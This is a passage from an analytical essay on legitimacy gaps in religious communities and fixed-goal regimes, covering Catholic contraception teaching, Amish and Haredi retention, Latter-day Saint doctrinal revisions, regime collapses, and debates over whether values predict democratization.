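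Opinion is now even more one-sided. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025) reports that 84% of American Catholics think the church should allow birth control. Among those who attend Mass every week, 72% wanted it allowed, compared with 90% of the rest. The Washington Times (2024) reported majorities for allowing it in six Latin American countries too, with 86% in Argentina.

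This wide legitimacy gap on one rule has not turned most Catholics against the institution. In Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics View Pope Leo Favorably* (2026), 78% had a favourable opinion of the pope. Younger members also show little sign of forcing a change. When Pew asked whether the church should be more inclusive even if that meant changing some teachings, 60% said yes, with no significant difference by age. Support for some reforms had fallen since 2024, from 64% to 59% for ordaining women as priests and from 69% to 63% for letting priests marry.

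The doctrine has held partly because ordinary members have no vote on it. The pope appoints the bishops, and the cardinals who will elect his successor. A reversal would also imply that earlier popes had been wrong on a serious moral question. Paul VI gave a version of this reason in *Humanae Vitae*, writing that some of the commission's proposals departed from the church's constant teaching.

Because contraception is private, church leaders can probably keep the teaching against it more easily while members follow their own habits. A couple can use it for decades and still go to communion, and a priest who doesn't ask need not confront them. A rule about something visible, like Iran's headscarf law, is much harder to leave unenforced without everyone noticing.

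### How religion declines between generations

*The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies first give up the parts of religion that take the most time and effort. Attendance at worship falls first, then the importance people attach to religion, and finally the share who say they belong to one. Going to Mass, for example, takes up part of every Sunday, while calling oneself Catholic takes almost no effort.

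These steps usually take place over several generations. In the explanation Stolz and colleagues favour, modern medicine and welfare states take over some of what religion used to provide. Parents still teach their children the faith but stop putting time and effort into practising it. Children tend to be persuaded more by what their elders do than by what they say, so they grow up less religious.

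A test of the sequence compared people under 40 with older people in surveys from 111 countries. In Senegal, which is very religious, young and old differed only in attendance. In Denmark, which is very secular, nearly all the difference between them was in whether they claimed a religion. Countries in between tended to show gaps on all three measures. A separate set of surveys from 58 countries gave much the same result.

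The comparison treats today's countries as different stages of one long process, which may be wrong. With only one survey for most countries, it also cannot rule out that people become more religious as they age, the same difficulty Inglehart faced in 1970. Stolz and colleagues followed 17 countries over time, but for at most about 40 years. Assuming the process runs at the same speed everywhere, they estimated from this that it takes close to 250 years in total. South Africa became more religious on all three measures.

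Other exceptions are more systematic. In Russia, Serbia, Georgia and other formerly communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, young people are about as religious as their elders, and sometimes more so. Stolz and colleagues attribute this to a religious and nationalist revival after communist repression, though they proposed this explanation after seeing the data. Countries with Muslim majorities show only the first two steps so far. In the most religious countries, such as Nigeria and Ethiopia, the gaps between generations are small or reversed, perhaps because the decline has not begun there. Israel does not fit either, partly because a growing share of its young people are children of very religious parents, who have larger families.

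### When dissenters leave

People who stop identifying with a religious community drop out of surveys of its members, which can make the community's beliefs look more stable than they are.

In a hypothetical community of 1,000 adults, 600 accept a founding rule and 400 reject it. Over some years 200 of them die, 120 who accepted the rule and 80 who rejected it. In the same period 200 young people raised in the community come of age, and only 60 accept the rule. Nobody changes their mind. If everyone stays, 540 of the 1,000 adults now accept the rule, or 54%.

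Suppose instead that 100 of those who reject the rule leave. The 540 who accept it are now 60% of the remaining 900 members, the same share as at the start. A survey of members would show no change in opinion, even though the community has shrunk by a tenth and support among current and former members combined has fallen by six percentage points. If another 100 opponents leave, support among members rises to 67.5%, and the leaders might think they were persuading people.

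The same effect may help explain why young and old Catholics give such similar answers. Young people who disagreed most strongly may no longer call themselves Catholic, so Pew would not have counted them as Catholics. About three in ten American Catholics attend Mass weekly. Even if all the others left, support for allowing birth control would fall only from 84% to 72%, still a large majority against the church's teaching.

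### The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox

The Amish, a Protestant group of mostly Swiss and German descent, travel by horse and buggy, dress plainly and restrict telephone use. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number in North America at 421,200, up 32% since 2017. Children decide as young adults whether to join the church, and at least 85% do.

Amish women have an average of 6.1 children, the demographer Cory Anderson said in an interview with Penn State, based on directories that cover roughly 90% of the Amish population. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) checked the directories against a large government survey and also found an average of just over six.

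At these rates, each couple has about 5.2 children who stay Amish. The group would maintain its size even if only a third of its children stayed. With the American average of about 1.5 children per woman, it would shrink by a quarter each generation even if every child stayed. Converts add little to its size, since Anderson found only 154 over the past 70 or 80 years.

Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, have similar birth rates. They organise their lives around religious law and the authority of rabbis, and many of the men study religious texts full-time. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) gives a population of 1.31 million and an average of 6.2 children per woman. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives 1.45 million people and 6.5 children per woman, down from 7.5 in 2003–2005.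 Nobody keeps an official list of Haredim, so estimates depend on how researchers identify them.

Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5% of young Haredim leave, while 1.5% of other young Israeli Jews join. The net loss cuts the Haredi population's annual growth only from 3.85% to 3.45%.

The share of people who leave Haredi communities has varied between cohorts. In *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious*, Tercatin reports figures from Out for Change, an organisation that helps people who leave. About 13% of people raised Haredi and born between 1957 and 1961 no longer identified as Haredi. The figure was around 7.5% for those born over the next two decades, then rose with each cohort to 12.5% for those born between 1997 and 2001. Most people who leave do so by 25, and some of the youngest cohort had not reached that age, so that group's final figure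 may be higher.

Adar Anisman, the organisation's head of research, links the earlier decline to the 1970s, when Haredi society closed itself off and leaving became harder. The recent rise has no clear explanation. Cahaner and Malach report that regular internet use among Haredi adults grew from 28% in 2008 to 69%. This may have made life outside easier to imagine, but the two trends could be unrelated.

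People who leave these communities can face financial and social hardship. In 2022–23 only 16% of Haredi boys took even one school-leaving exam, compared with 86% of pupils in the other Jewish state schools. Of men who had left the Haredi community, 58% worked in low-skilled jobs, compared with 33% of those who had stayed. Only 54% of former Haredim were satisfied with their finances, compared with 73% of current ones. Amish children usually finish school at about 14, and baptised members who leave may face shunning, though Stone and colleagues note that its severity varies widely between Amish groups.

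Only a tenth of the former Haredim whom Out for Change surveyed had lost all contact with their parents. According to official survey data, two-thirds of former Haredim still called themselves religious or traditional-religious, and only 18% were secular. Haredi society is therefore losing many people who accept much of Judaism but want a less restrictive life. In the numerical example, the departure of such people makes the remaining members look stricter.

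### Do costly rules make a group stronger?

The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) argued in *Sacrifice and stigma* that asking a lot of members helps religious groups do well. Worship and mutual aid are better when everyone takes part, so people who enjoy the benefits but contribute little make the group worse for others. Leaders can't measure commitment directly, but they can see whether someone wears the required clothes or drinks alcohol.

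Suppose membership is worth 12 points to a committed person and 5 to a half-committed one. The group then adopts a strict dress code. This lowers the value of membership by 3 points for the committed person, but by 6 for the half-committed person, because she has more friends and work outside the group. Membership is now worth less than nothing to her, so she leaves. If the departure of people like her makes the group livelier and raises its value to committed members from 12 to 16, they end up with 13 points after subtracting 3 for the dress code. They are better off by one point, even though the dress code has no value in itself.

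Some evidence supports this. In American surveys from 1987 to 1989, reanalysed in McBride's *Why Churches Need Free-riders* (2014), Latter-day Saints, Jehovah's Witnesses and members of strict Protestant churches gave an average of 3.4% of their income to their churches, while members of less strict churches, excluding Catholics, gave 2.2%. But strictness did not reliably predict giving. Latter-day Saints gave 6.2%, while Jehovah's Witnesses gave only 2.0%, less than Presbyterians, though Witnesses may contribute more in time than in money.

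McBride mainly objects that strict churches keep, and even seek out, many people who contribute little. Nearly 8 million Jehovah's Witnesses preach from door to door, and about as many others attend meetings but do not preach. Latter-day Saint leaders send visitors to members who have become inactive. McBride argues that people learn commitment by taking part, so a church that admitted only the committed would eventually run out of them. In his version, strict rules screen out people who are unlikely ever to commit. Groups such as the Amish go further and invest almost entirely in their own children.

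Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, raises a different problem, which is that the theory accounts less well for groups that ask for moderate sacrifice than for those that ask for a great deal or none. The theory also cannot explain Amish growth through recruitment, because the Amish recruit hardly anyone. Strictness may still help them grow indirectly, by discouraging birth control. Stone and colleagues found modest signs of birth control among the Amish as a whole, but no such signs among farming families without telephones, who probably belong to stricter groups.

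A strict dress code may drive out the half-committed, as Iannaccone described, but an education that leaves people unable to earn a living elsewhere keeps them in. The drop in Haredi departures after the community closed itself off fits this explanation better than screening. An 85% retention rate therefore does not mean that 85% accept the rules, because it also includes people who could not afford to leave. Outsiders also bear part of the cost. The number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, which Cahaner and Malach think was probably due to more generous state support.

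### Revision by revelation

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon church, has twice changed rules that its leaders had presented as God's will. Its doctrine that God gives new revelations to the church's president made this easier, because members can accept a new instruction without concluding that the old one was a mistake.

Joseph Smith, the founder of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, introduced plural marriage, in which a man has several wives, in the early 1840s. Congress passed laws against it from the 1860s, and the Supreme Court upheld them. In September 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, issued the Manifesto, a statement advising members to obey the law. On 6 October a church conference accepted it as binding. The church's *Official Declaration 1* reprints the statement and the conference's motion.

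The Manifesto cited the law and did not mention revelation. As the church's *Official Declaration 1, Manifesto* acknowledges, some members said that Woodruff had simply given in to pressure. He had said that he was acting for the "temporal salvation of the church", in a passage quoted by Book of Mormon Central (2021). In November 1891 he told members God had shown him that, without the Manifesto, the government would have confiscated the temples and imprisoned the leaders, and plural marriage would have stopped anyway. A believer can see the Manifesto as God's guidance and an outsider can see it as a sensible surrender, but both would agree that federal pressure prompted it.

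The change took years to settle. According to Utah Education Network's *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, leaders advised men to avoid appearing to live with their plural wives but to keep supporting them. The resulting confusion led to a firmer ban early in the twentieth century. Some people who rejected the change later formed separate groups that still practise polygamy. The church kept Smith's revelation on plural marriage in its scriptures.

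The other revision concerned race. From the mid-1800s the church did not ordain Black men to its priesthood, which most other male members could enter, and it barred Black men and women from important temple rites. Leaders believed that only a revelation could end the practice, according to the church's *Official Declaration 2* (1978). Pressure over the ban grew as the church spread worldwide, according to Utah State University. On 1 June 1978 President Spencer Kimball told other leaders that he had received such a revelation. They approved it, and a church conference approved it unanimously in September. By the end of the year missionaries had arrived in Ghana and Nigeria.

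That vote is weak evidence of what members thought, because they voted by raising their hands in front of one another. The old justifications also outlasted the rule. The church did not explicitly disavow the theory that black skin was a sign of divine disfavour until 2013, according to MPR News' *Mormon church explains past ban on black priests* (2013).

Woodruff and Kimball were both 83 when they made these changes, so neither reform had to wait for a younger cohort to take over the leadership. The Catholic Church has no comparable procedure. It teaches that God's public revelation ended with the apostles, so a pope must present any change as a better understanding of what the church already believed. The Second Vatican Council did this for religious freedom in 1965. It would be harder to do for contraception, which several popes have explicitly condemned.

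### What applies to states

Some states also have someone who can reinterpret the founding doctrine. In January 1988 Ayatollah Khomeini ruled that preserving Islamic government took priority even over prayer, fasting and pilgrimage, which gave Iran's leaders a religious reason to set religious rules aside when they needed to. But the Latter-day Saints gave up plural marriage because the US government was about to take their temples. Most states have no government above them, so their rulers can refuse to change for longer.

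Selection is weaker in states than in churches because leaving is harder. An emigrant needs money, another country's permission to enter, and often a new language. Most people who reject the official goals therefore stay, and some of them work in the civil service or the police. A church can also survive shrinking more easily than a state, which needs workers and soldiers. Mass emigration, for example, hastened East Germany's collapse.

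Iannaccone's screening argument hardly applies to a whole population, because people become citizens by birth and cannot easily resign. A demanding rule therefore binds the unwilling as well as the committed and mostly creates resentment. The argument may still apply to a ruling party or a volunteer militia, which can choose its members and make heavy demands on them.

Staying in a community is also stronger evidence of acceptance when members can leave. A Catholic who ignores *Humanae Vitae* but remains in the church probably accepts something about the church, since she could easily leave. This is close to Madison's idea of tacit assent. The inference is weaker for a Haredi man with no qualifications he could use outside his community, and weaker still for someone whose government can stop people from leaving the country.

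Differences in birth rates can change a state as well as a church without any use of force. Regev and Miletzky project that Haredim will grow from 13% of Israel's population to between 18% and 23% by 2065, depending on how far their fertility falls. If a regime's supporters have more children than its opponents and most of those children keep their parents' views, cohort replacement will narrow the legitimacy gap.

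## When a legitimacy gap brings a regime down

Three of the six regimes have lost or abandoned their founding goals, and the width of the legitimacy gap does not distinguish them from the three that have not.

| Case | What was fixed | Widest gap measured | Main source of change | Who enforced | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Socialism and Party rule | 84% of emigrants rejected residence permits, but only 15% free state medicine | Replacement and events | Party, KGB, colleagues | Leaders revised the goals, and the state dissolved in 1991 |
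| East Germany | Socialism under the SED | 85% of Leipzig pupils thought leaders misused power (October 1989) | Mostly events | Stasi, police, militia | Collapsed in 1989–90 |
| Franco's Spain | Twelve principles | About half rejected the ban on parties | Slow social change, then events | Police, sworn officials | Its own parliament approved free elections in 1976 |
| Iran | Islamic state, with compulsory hijab in ordinary law | 73% wanted religion separate from the state, and 45% rejected the hijab rule | Mostly events | Police, Revolutionary Guards, courts, cameras | The regime survives, but many women ignore the hijab rule |
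| China | Communist Party rule | Up to about half on the system of government | No steady trend between cohorts | Police, neighbourhood committees, facial recognition | The Party survives and has dropped several unpopular policies |
| Religious communities (US Catholics) | Ban on contraception | 84% | Unclear, since dissenters also leave | Hardly anyone | The teaching stands, and most members ignore it |

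These percentages come from different questions and very different samples, so small differences between rows mean nothing. Even so, Spain's regime changed and China's survived with a gap of about half the population in each, and one of the widest gaps is in a church that is in no danger of collapse. East Germany's 85% was measured in the weeks when the regime was already falling, up from 49% a year earlier.

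Cohort replacement explains less of these gaps than one might expect. It may have mattered more inside the state, where it brought younger leaders to power in Moscow and Madrid.

In each regime that fell, people with the authority to defend the founding goals chose not to at a decisive moment. Gorbachev opened the doctrine to debate, the commanders in Leipzig let the march pass, and Spain's National Council did not appeal against the reform. In Beijing in 1989 and across Iran in January 2026, by contrast, leaders chose force and enough armed men obeyed. Other explanations for the difference fit less well. Mass protest was decisive in East Germany, but in the Soviet Union it came after reform from above. A new leader helped in Moscow and Madrid, yet Iran got a new supreme leader in 2026 and kept its system.

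Six cases are enough to suggest this explanation but too few to test it. All three collapses happened in Europe between 1975 and 1991, and East Germany's depended on a decision in Moscow, so they are closer to two independent events than three. Researchers with data on many more countries have mostly asked more broadly whether people's values determine what kind of regime they live under.

### The theory of congruence

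The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued in *A Theory of Stable Democracy* (1961) that a government tends to be stable when its pattern of authority resembles those in the rest of society. By patterns of authority, he meant how people give orders and answer back in families, schools, workplaces and parties. His example of a mismatch was Germany's Weimar Republic, which had a very democratic constitution in a country of authoritarian homes and schools. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, an essay of April 2026, argues that older theories of democratic stability would have highlighted the risk of recent democratic backsliding.

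Eckstein's theory was about habits of authority, and he did not say which side of a mismatch would change. Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel argued that institutions move towards supplying the level of freedom that citizens' values lead them to demand. They wrote in *The Role of Ordinary People in Democratization* (2008) that democracy becomes effective when ordinary people acquire the resources and values to put real pressure on elites.

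If each cohort demands more freedom than the last, while a fixed-goal regime supplies only as much as its founders chose, the shortfall grows every year until the regime liberalises or falls. Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future Is Democratic*, compares the process to magma gathering under a crust. He measures demand with an index of emancipative values, which runs from 0 to 1. It averages answers to twelve questions about gender equality, independence in children, a say in public affairs, and tolerance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. Countries that score higher are much more democratic, though Welzel concedes that this correlation does not show the causal mechanism.

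The theory also holds only if rulers depend on mass support and people give or withhold it because of their values, not because of what the regime pays them.

### Testing values against regime change

Swedes may be tolerant and democratic because tolerance produced democracy, because democracy made people tolerant, or because something in Swedish history produced both. Comparing Sweden with Belarus cannot separate these explanations. Comparing each country with itself over time is better because it controls for whatever stays constant about the country.

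In *Democracy by demand?*, Dahlum and Knutsen made both comparisons. They used Inglehart and Welzel's own index of self-expression values, which combines trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, tolerance of homosexuality, happiness and a wish for more liberty. Across 58 countries they reproduced the strong correlation, but it weakened when they added further controls. It disappeared when they also replaced the original measure of democracy, which includes a corruption score, with Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. Teorell and Hadenius had found the same sensitivity a decade earlier in *Democracy without Democratic Values* (2006).

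The comparison over time needed a values score for every year, but the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had run only five waves between 1981 and 2009. Dahlum and Knutsen therefore estimated the missing years from regional surveys and other data. They tested the method by treating known scores as missing, and its estimates were accurate. They found no effect of values on how democratic a country was, on its chance of becoming a democracy or on a democracy's chance of surviving. They also found no effect for any of the five components of the values score.

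The histories of individual countries make the result less surprising. South Africa and Taiwan became much more democratic without a shift in values. In Belarus, values moved considerably towards self-expression between 1990 and 2008, but the dictatorship remained. Even where self-expression values were below the median, 80% of regime changes were towards democracy.

Influence in the other direction was easier to find, as countries with long experience of democracy went on to develop more liberal values. In 1959–60, about a decade after West Germany became a democracy, 19% of its people thought most others could be trusted. By 2013 the German figure was 45%.

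Welzel, Inglehart and Kruse replied in *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization* (2016) that panel regressions, the statistical models behind such comparisons, cannot capture the logic of their theory. The objection has some merit. If pressure builds for decades and institutions then change all at once, a model that looks for a response a few years after each small shift in values may miss it. Dahlum and Knutsen did try several delays of up to eight years and also modelled transitions separately, but nobody has fifty years of surveys from many dictatorships. However, if a gap can go unanswered for decades, its size is almost no help in predicting whether a ruler has two years left or forty.

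Another line of research measures support for democracy directly, which is closer to legitimacy than tolerance or trust is. Claassen (2019), in *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?*, combined 1,390 national surveys into yearly estimates for 135 countries, with up to 29 years for each. His basic model predicts a country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, as follows:

democracy this year = 1.141 × democracy last year − 0.163 × democracy the year before + 0.264 × support last year + other influences

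Support is measured in standard deviations, so a rise of one standard deviation adds about a quarter of a point the following year. But the first two terms together carry forward about 98% of any gain from year to year (1.141 − 0.163 = 0.978). If support stays at that higher level, the total gain approaches about 12 points (0.264 ÷ 0.022), with roughly half of that reached after 30 years.

When Claassen separated the two kinds of regime, the effect was clear in democracies (0.318) and indistinguishable from zero in autocracies (0.090). His explanation, quoted in Democracy Digest's *Understanding the roots of democratic backsliding*, is that autocracies respond less to public opinion and are better able to repress dissent. That is plausible, but the evidence for a difference is thin. In his other model, which allows for fixed differences between countries, the estimate for autocracies was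 slightly larger than the one for democracies (0.917 against 0.810) but far too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect in autocracies is therefore better described as unknown than as absent.

Even the finding for democracies may not hold. Claassen's estimates of support are uncertain, especially in years without a survey, but his models treated them as exact. Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, reran the models with that uncertainty included, and support no longer had a statistically significant effect. When they added a third more survey data, the estimated effect became more precise and moved closer to zero. They think public support may matter only over the long run, and that decisions by elites may explain when regimes change. Hu, Tai and Solt (2024), in *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change*, concluded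 that the effect of democracy on public support also remains unsettled.

### Predicting democracy from generations

Welzel's 2021 article explicitly forecasts that democracy will spread as older generations die, because young people in most countries hold more emancipative values than their elders and values formed in youth tend to last. As support, he cites several countries, including East Germany, that had regimes far more autocratic than their people's values in the 1970s and 1980s and later became democracies.

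Foa, Mounk and Klassen (2022), in *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, disputed both the trend and its use as a forecast. Their *Online Appendix* (2022) shows that in 29 countries that were not full democracies in 1995, the average on the emancipative index rose from 0.35 in the first survey to 0.36 in the latest. China's average fell from 0.41 to 0.39, and Iran's rose from 0.31 to 0.33.

They argued that Welzel's rising trend comes from his method of estimating past values. He treats today's differences between old and young as cohort effects, projects them backwards and adds a yearly increase. This can produce odd results, such as Spaniards growing more liberal in the decade after Franco took power, or present-day Saudi Arabia being more liberal than Sweden was between the world wars. Several of the mismatched countries, including Chile and Czechoslovakia, had no World Values Survey before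 1990.

East Germany shows the danger of inferring past values from a later survey. Although the Leipzig surveys measured support for the state rather than emancipative values, they recorded rises and falls that nobody could reconstruct by comparing old and young respondents in a survey taken later.

Foa and colleagues also checked the forecast. They used values and Freedom House scores from 2013 to list the countries that the theory predicted would become more or less democratic, then compared those predictions with what had happened by about 2020.

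| Expected change | Countries | More democratic | No change | Less democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More democratic | 37 | 7 (19%) | 21 | 9 (24%) |
| Less democratic | 40 | 6 (15%) | 21 | 13 (33%) |

The index explained about 1% of the variation in what happened. Democracy was declining worldwide in these years, which made the second row easier to predict. The appendix mistakenly lists Japan, Pakistan and the Philippines in both groups. A few misplaced countries would not explain the forecast's failure, but seven years is a short test for a theory about generations.

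Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022) replied in *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic* that a worldwide generational shift is slowly moving legitimacy from autocracy to democracy. Foa and colleagues also see good reasons to expect another wave of democratisation, but they deny that surveys of values can show when, where or why it will come.

*Cohort Effects of Democratization on Diffuse Regime Support and Emancipative Values*, a June 2026 working paper by Chavez, raises a problem for both sides. Chavez tested whether people who spent more of the years from 16 to 25 under democracy support it more. He compared birth cohorts across fifty countries that had become democracies at different times, with about 142,000 respondents on the main question. He found no effect, even though his data could have detected a very small one.

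Tolerance of homosexuality rose from cohort to cohort. But it also rose among people who were already over 25 when their country became a democracy, and there was no jump at the transition, so something other than growing up under democracy must explain at least part of the rise. Generations can therefore differ even if the regimes they grew up under did not cause the difference, and such a difference does not mean that the younger generation wants a different regime.

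### Regimes that do without legitimacy

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that losing legitimacy threatens an authoritarian regime less than the organisation of an alternative does. People who despise the government but see no alternative have no choice to make, so they carry on as usual. Loss of legitimacy is also an easy explanation to misuse, because after any collapse one can say that the regime must have lost it.

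Spain fits his argument well, because conservative officials could hope to win elections. In the Soviet Union, rival centres of power grew up only after Gorbachev allowed competitive elections. East Germany is harder for the theory to explain, since its organised opposition was still tiny a few months before the regime collapsed. West Germany seems to have been an already organised alternative, but counting it as one stretches the theory, because it had existed for forty years without bringing the SED down.

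An alternative also attracts people only if they prefer it to what they have. Rejection of the official goals may therefore be necessary but not enough to bring a regime down, which would explain why surveys of values predict so little.

Johannes Gerschewski's *The three pillars of stability* (2013) describes legitimacy as one of three supports for a regime, alongside repression and co-optation, which means binding influential people to the regime with office, money or favours. A regime that loses one support can rely more on the others. Dahlum and Knutsen list some of the methods, such as improving public services, giving posts to potential opponents, and restricting the press and the communications people need to organise. They add that rulers who see liberal values spreading have extra reason to spend on these measures, so a wide gap may lead to more repression instead of reform.

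The other supports cannot fully replace legitimacy. Officials who serve for their careers may accept a better offer, as some members of the Cortes did when they voted for elections and then won seats. Repression requires people willing to carry it out, and those people belong to the same society as everyone else.

### Defection

Most dictators who lose power by force lose it to people who worked for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. Svolik was counting removals of leaders, and many coups leave the regime's goals unchanged. But some lead to more change than their organisers planned. Dahlum and Knutsen give the example of Portugal, where a military coup in 1974 led to democracy.

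Defection matters for protest too. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones (53% against 26%), and campaigns did better when members of the security forces changed sides. It is hard to tell how much these defections caused success and how much they resulted from it, because soldiers have every reason to desert a government that already seems to be losing. Kuran's thresholds apply to soldiers as much as to demonstrators, but a soldier who defects too early may face a court martial.

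A regime can often survive a single refusal to carry out its orders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. Other officers took over, the army cleared the streets, and a military court sent Xu to prison. In Leipzig that October the local commanders held back when no decision came from Berlin, and nobody replaced them. The contrast suggests that refusal brings a regime down when its leadership is divided or absent, and that a united leadership can usually find someone else to carry out the order.

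The source of leaders' unity may also fade as generations change. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that regimes born in violent revolution, including those of China, Iran and the Soviet Union, are unusually durable because the struggle leaves behind a cohesive elite and a loyal army. Veterans of the revolution still ran China in 1989, but none were left at the top of the Soviet Union by 1985. If they are right, the turnover that endangers a fixed-goal regime is among the few thousand people who run it, and surveys of the public hardly cover them. In the six cases, the closest thing to a survey of this group is the 1976 vote in the Spanish Cortes, when military members opposed reform far more often than their colleagues did.

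### Channels from gap to change

In the six cases, the legitimacy gap acted through seven channels. Several usually worked together.

- Change of rulers: an old leader dies or loses office, and a successor revises the goals or lets others do so. This began the end in Moscow and Madrid. It depends heavily on who the successor is.
- Refusal by enforcers: police, soldiers or officials do not carry out an order, or guardians of the rules leave their powers unused. The commanders in Leipzig and Spain's National Council both did this in their own ways.
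- Cascades of protest: protest spreads as in Kuran's model, until the crowd outgrows the force available. Surveillance makes the start harder but did not prevent it in Leipzig in 1989 or in Chinese cities in 2022.
- Mass non-compliance: people break a rule separately and in such numbers that punishing them costs too much. Iranian women did this with the headscarf and Catholics with contraception. It can empty a rule of force and leave the institution standing.
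- Withdrawal of work: strikes helped push Spain's government towards reform, and absenteeism and indifference weakened the Soviet economy. Rulers with oil income are less exposed, because they can pay for repression and favours without relying as much on their people's labour.
- Exit: emigration hastened East Germany's collapse in 1989. In calmer times departures can help rulers by removing opponents, as they do in some religious communities.
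- Outside pressure: a foreign power withdraws its protection, sets conditions or threatens force. Moscow's refusal to rescue the SED, the European Community's exclusion of dictatorships and the US government's threat to Latter-day Saint temples all worked this way.

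## Whether a regime can shape the next generation's values

All seven channels depend on a legitimacy gap. If a regime could raise each new cohort to share its goals, the gap would never open, and the regime could keep those goals fixed with little resistance. Most fixed-goal regimes have tried to do this through schools, youth leagues and control of the press. Economists have a simple model of the obstacles they face, chiefly the influence of parents.

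### A model of parents and everyone else

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models a population in which each person holds one of two values and each parent has one child. Parents try to pass on their own value. If a parent fails, the child copies a randomly chosen adult, who represents teachers, friends and everyone else outside the family.

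Parents want the best for their children but judge it by their own preferences, which Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy". Every parent therefore wants their child to share their value, but passing it on takes effort. Parents with a rare value have to work harder at this than parents with a common one, whose children will probably pick it up anyway.

Suppose one value is loyalty to a regime's founding goal and the other is dissent from it. The basic equation is:

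change in loyal share per generation = loyal share × dissenting share × (loyal parents' success rate − dissenting parents' success rate)

*Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) gives the simplest version, in which a parent's success rate is the share of adults who hold the other value multiplied by how strongly the parent cares.

If 80% of adults are loyal and both kinds of parent care with a strength of 0.5, loyal parents succeed 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and dissenting parents 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). The loyal share then changes by 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.4), or about −5 points, to 75%. It keeps falling by smaller steps until it reaches 50%, where both kinds of parent try equally hard. If dissenting parents cared twice as much as loyal ones, the loyal share would settle at a third. Neither value dies out, because the rarer one becomes, the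 harder its holders work to pass it on.

The state may also control schools. Bisin and Verdier's survey describes a model by Carvalho in which schools or the media transmit an official value in place of the randomly chosen adult. A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose schools and the media make loyalists of a quarter of the children whose parents fail to pass on their values, and the rest copy a random adult as before. A child whose parents fail now becomes loyal with a probability of 85% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8). Loyal parents then put slightly less effort into passing on their values, and dissenting parents put in slightly more. In the next generation, 86% of children from loyal families and 49% of children from dissenting families are loyal, or 79% of all children.

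The table shows the loyal share over several generations for different degrees of state control.

| Outside influence under state control | Start | 1 generation | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% | 71% | 66% | 63% | 50% |
| A quarter | 80% | 79% | 77% | 76% | 76% | 71% |
| 60% | 80% | 84% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 100% |

With these numbers, dissent eventually dies out if the state controls more than half of the influence outside the family. That threshold equals the rate at which dissenting parents pass on their values when almost everyone else is loyal, so above it the state wins over their children faster than it loses the children of loyalists. Even with 60% control, though, a tenth of the population still dissents after four generations, or roughly a century.

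The model leaves out adults who change their minds, and in most of the six cases they moved opinion faster than generational replacement did. It also assumes that dissenting parents want dissenting children. Where people can lose their careers or their freedom for dissent, a parent who hates the regime may still prefer a child who fits in. Bisin and Verdier discuss models in which parents also consider how useful a value will be to their child, and in some of these the minority assimilates. Repression may therefore work partly by changing what parents are willing to teach.

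How hard parents try to pass on their values also depends on how common they think those values are. In another model in the survey, a minority that overestimates its own size makes too little effort and can disappear. Preference falsification should have the opposite effect, because dissenters who never hear one another will think they are rarer than they are and will have more reason to teach their views at home.

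### What East Germans kept

East Germany is the best available test of what decades of state control can do to people's values. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) compared East Germans with West Germans. The comparison is useful because the victorious powers drew the border for reasons unrelated to what Germans on either side wanted, and average incomes in the two halves were almost the same before the war.

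In 1997 and 2002, a large household survey asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to say that this was only or mostly the state's job. In 1997 the gap was 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on the question, after allowing for income, education and occupation. The gap was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest.

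Emigration might explain some of this, because about 3 million people left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may have liked state provision more to begin with. But a difference due only to who left should not shrink as people get used to a new system, and this one shrank. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if it kept shrinking at the same rate. They attributed about a third of the convergence to cohort replacement and two-thirds to people changing their minds.

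The forecast now looks too optimistic. By 2017, when the survey repeated the questions, convergence had slowed sharply on most of them. The difference on support for the sick had narrowed by only 1.5 points in fifteen years, to almost 10 points, and at that rate would take about another century to close. People who had answered all three surveys had not moved significantly closer together since 2002, so most of the convergence after that year came from generational replacement.

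Some of the difference also passed to people who had never lived under communism. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East were more likely to favour state support for families and old people. Being born in the East had no measurable effect in itself. The sample had fewer than 900 people and one of the two results is statistically weak, but the findings fit a model in which parents matter more than surroundings.

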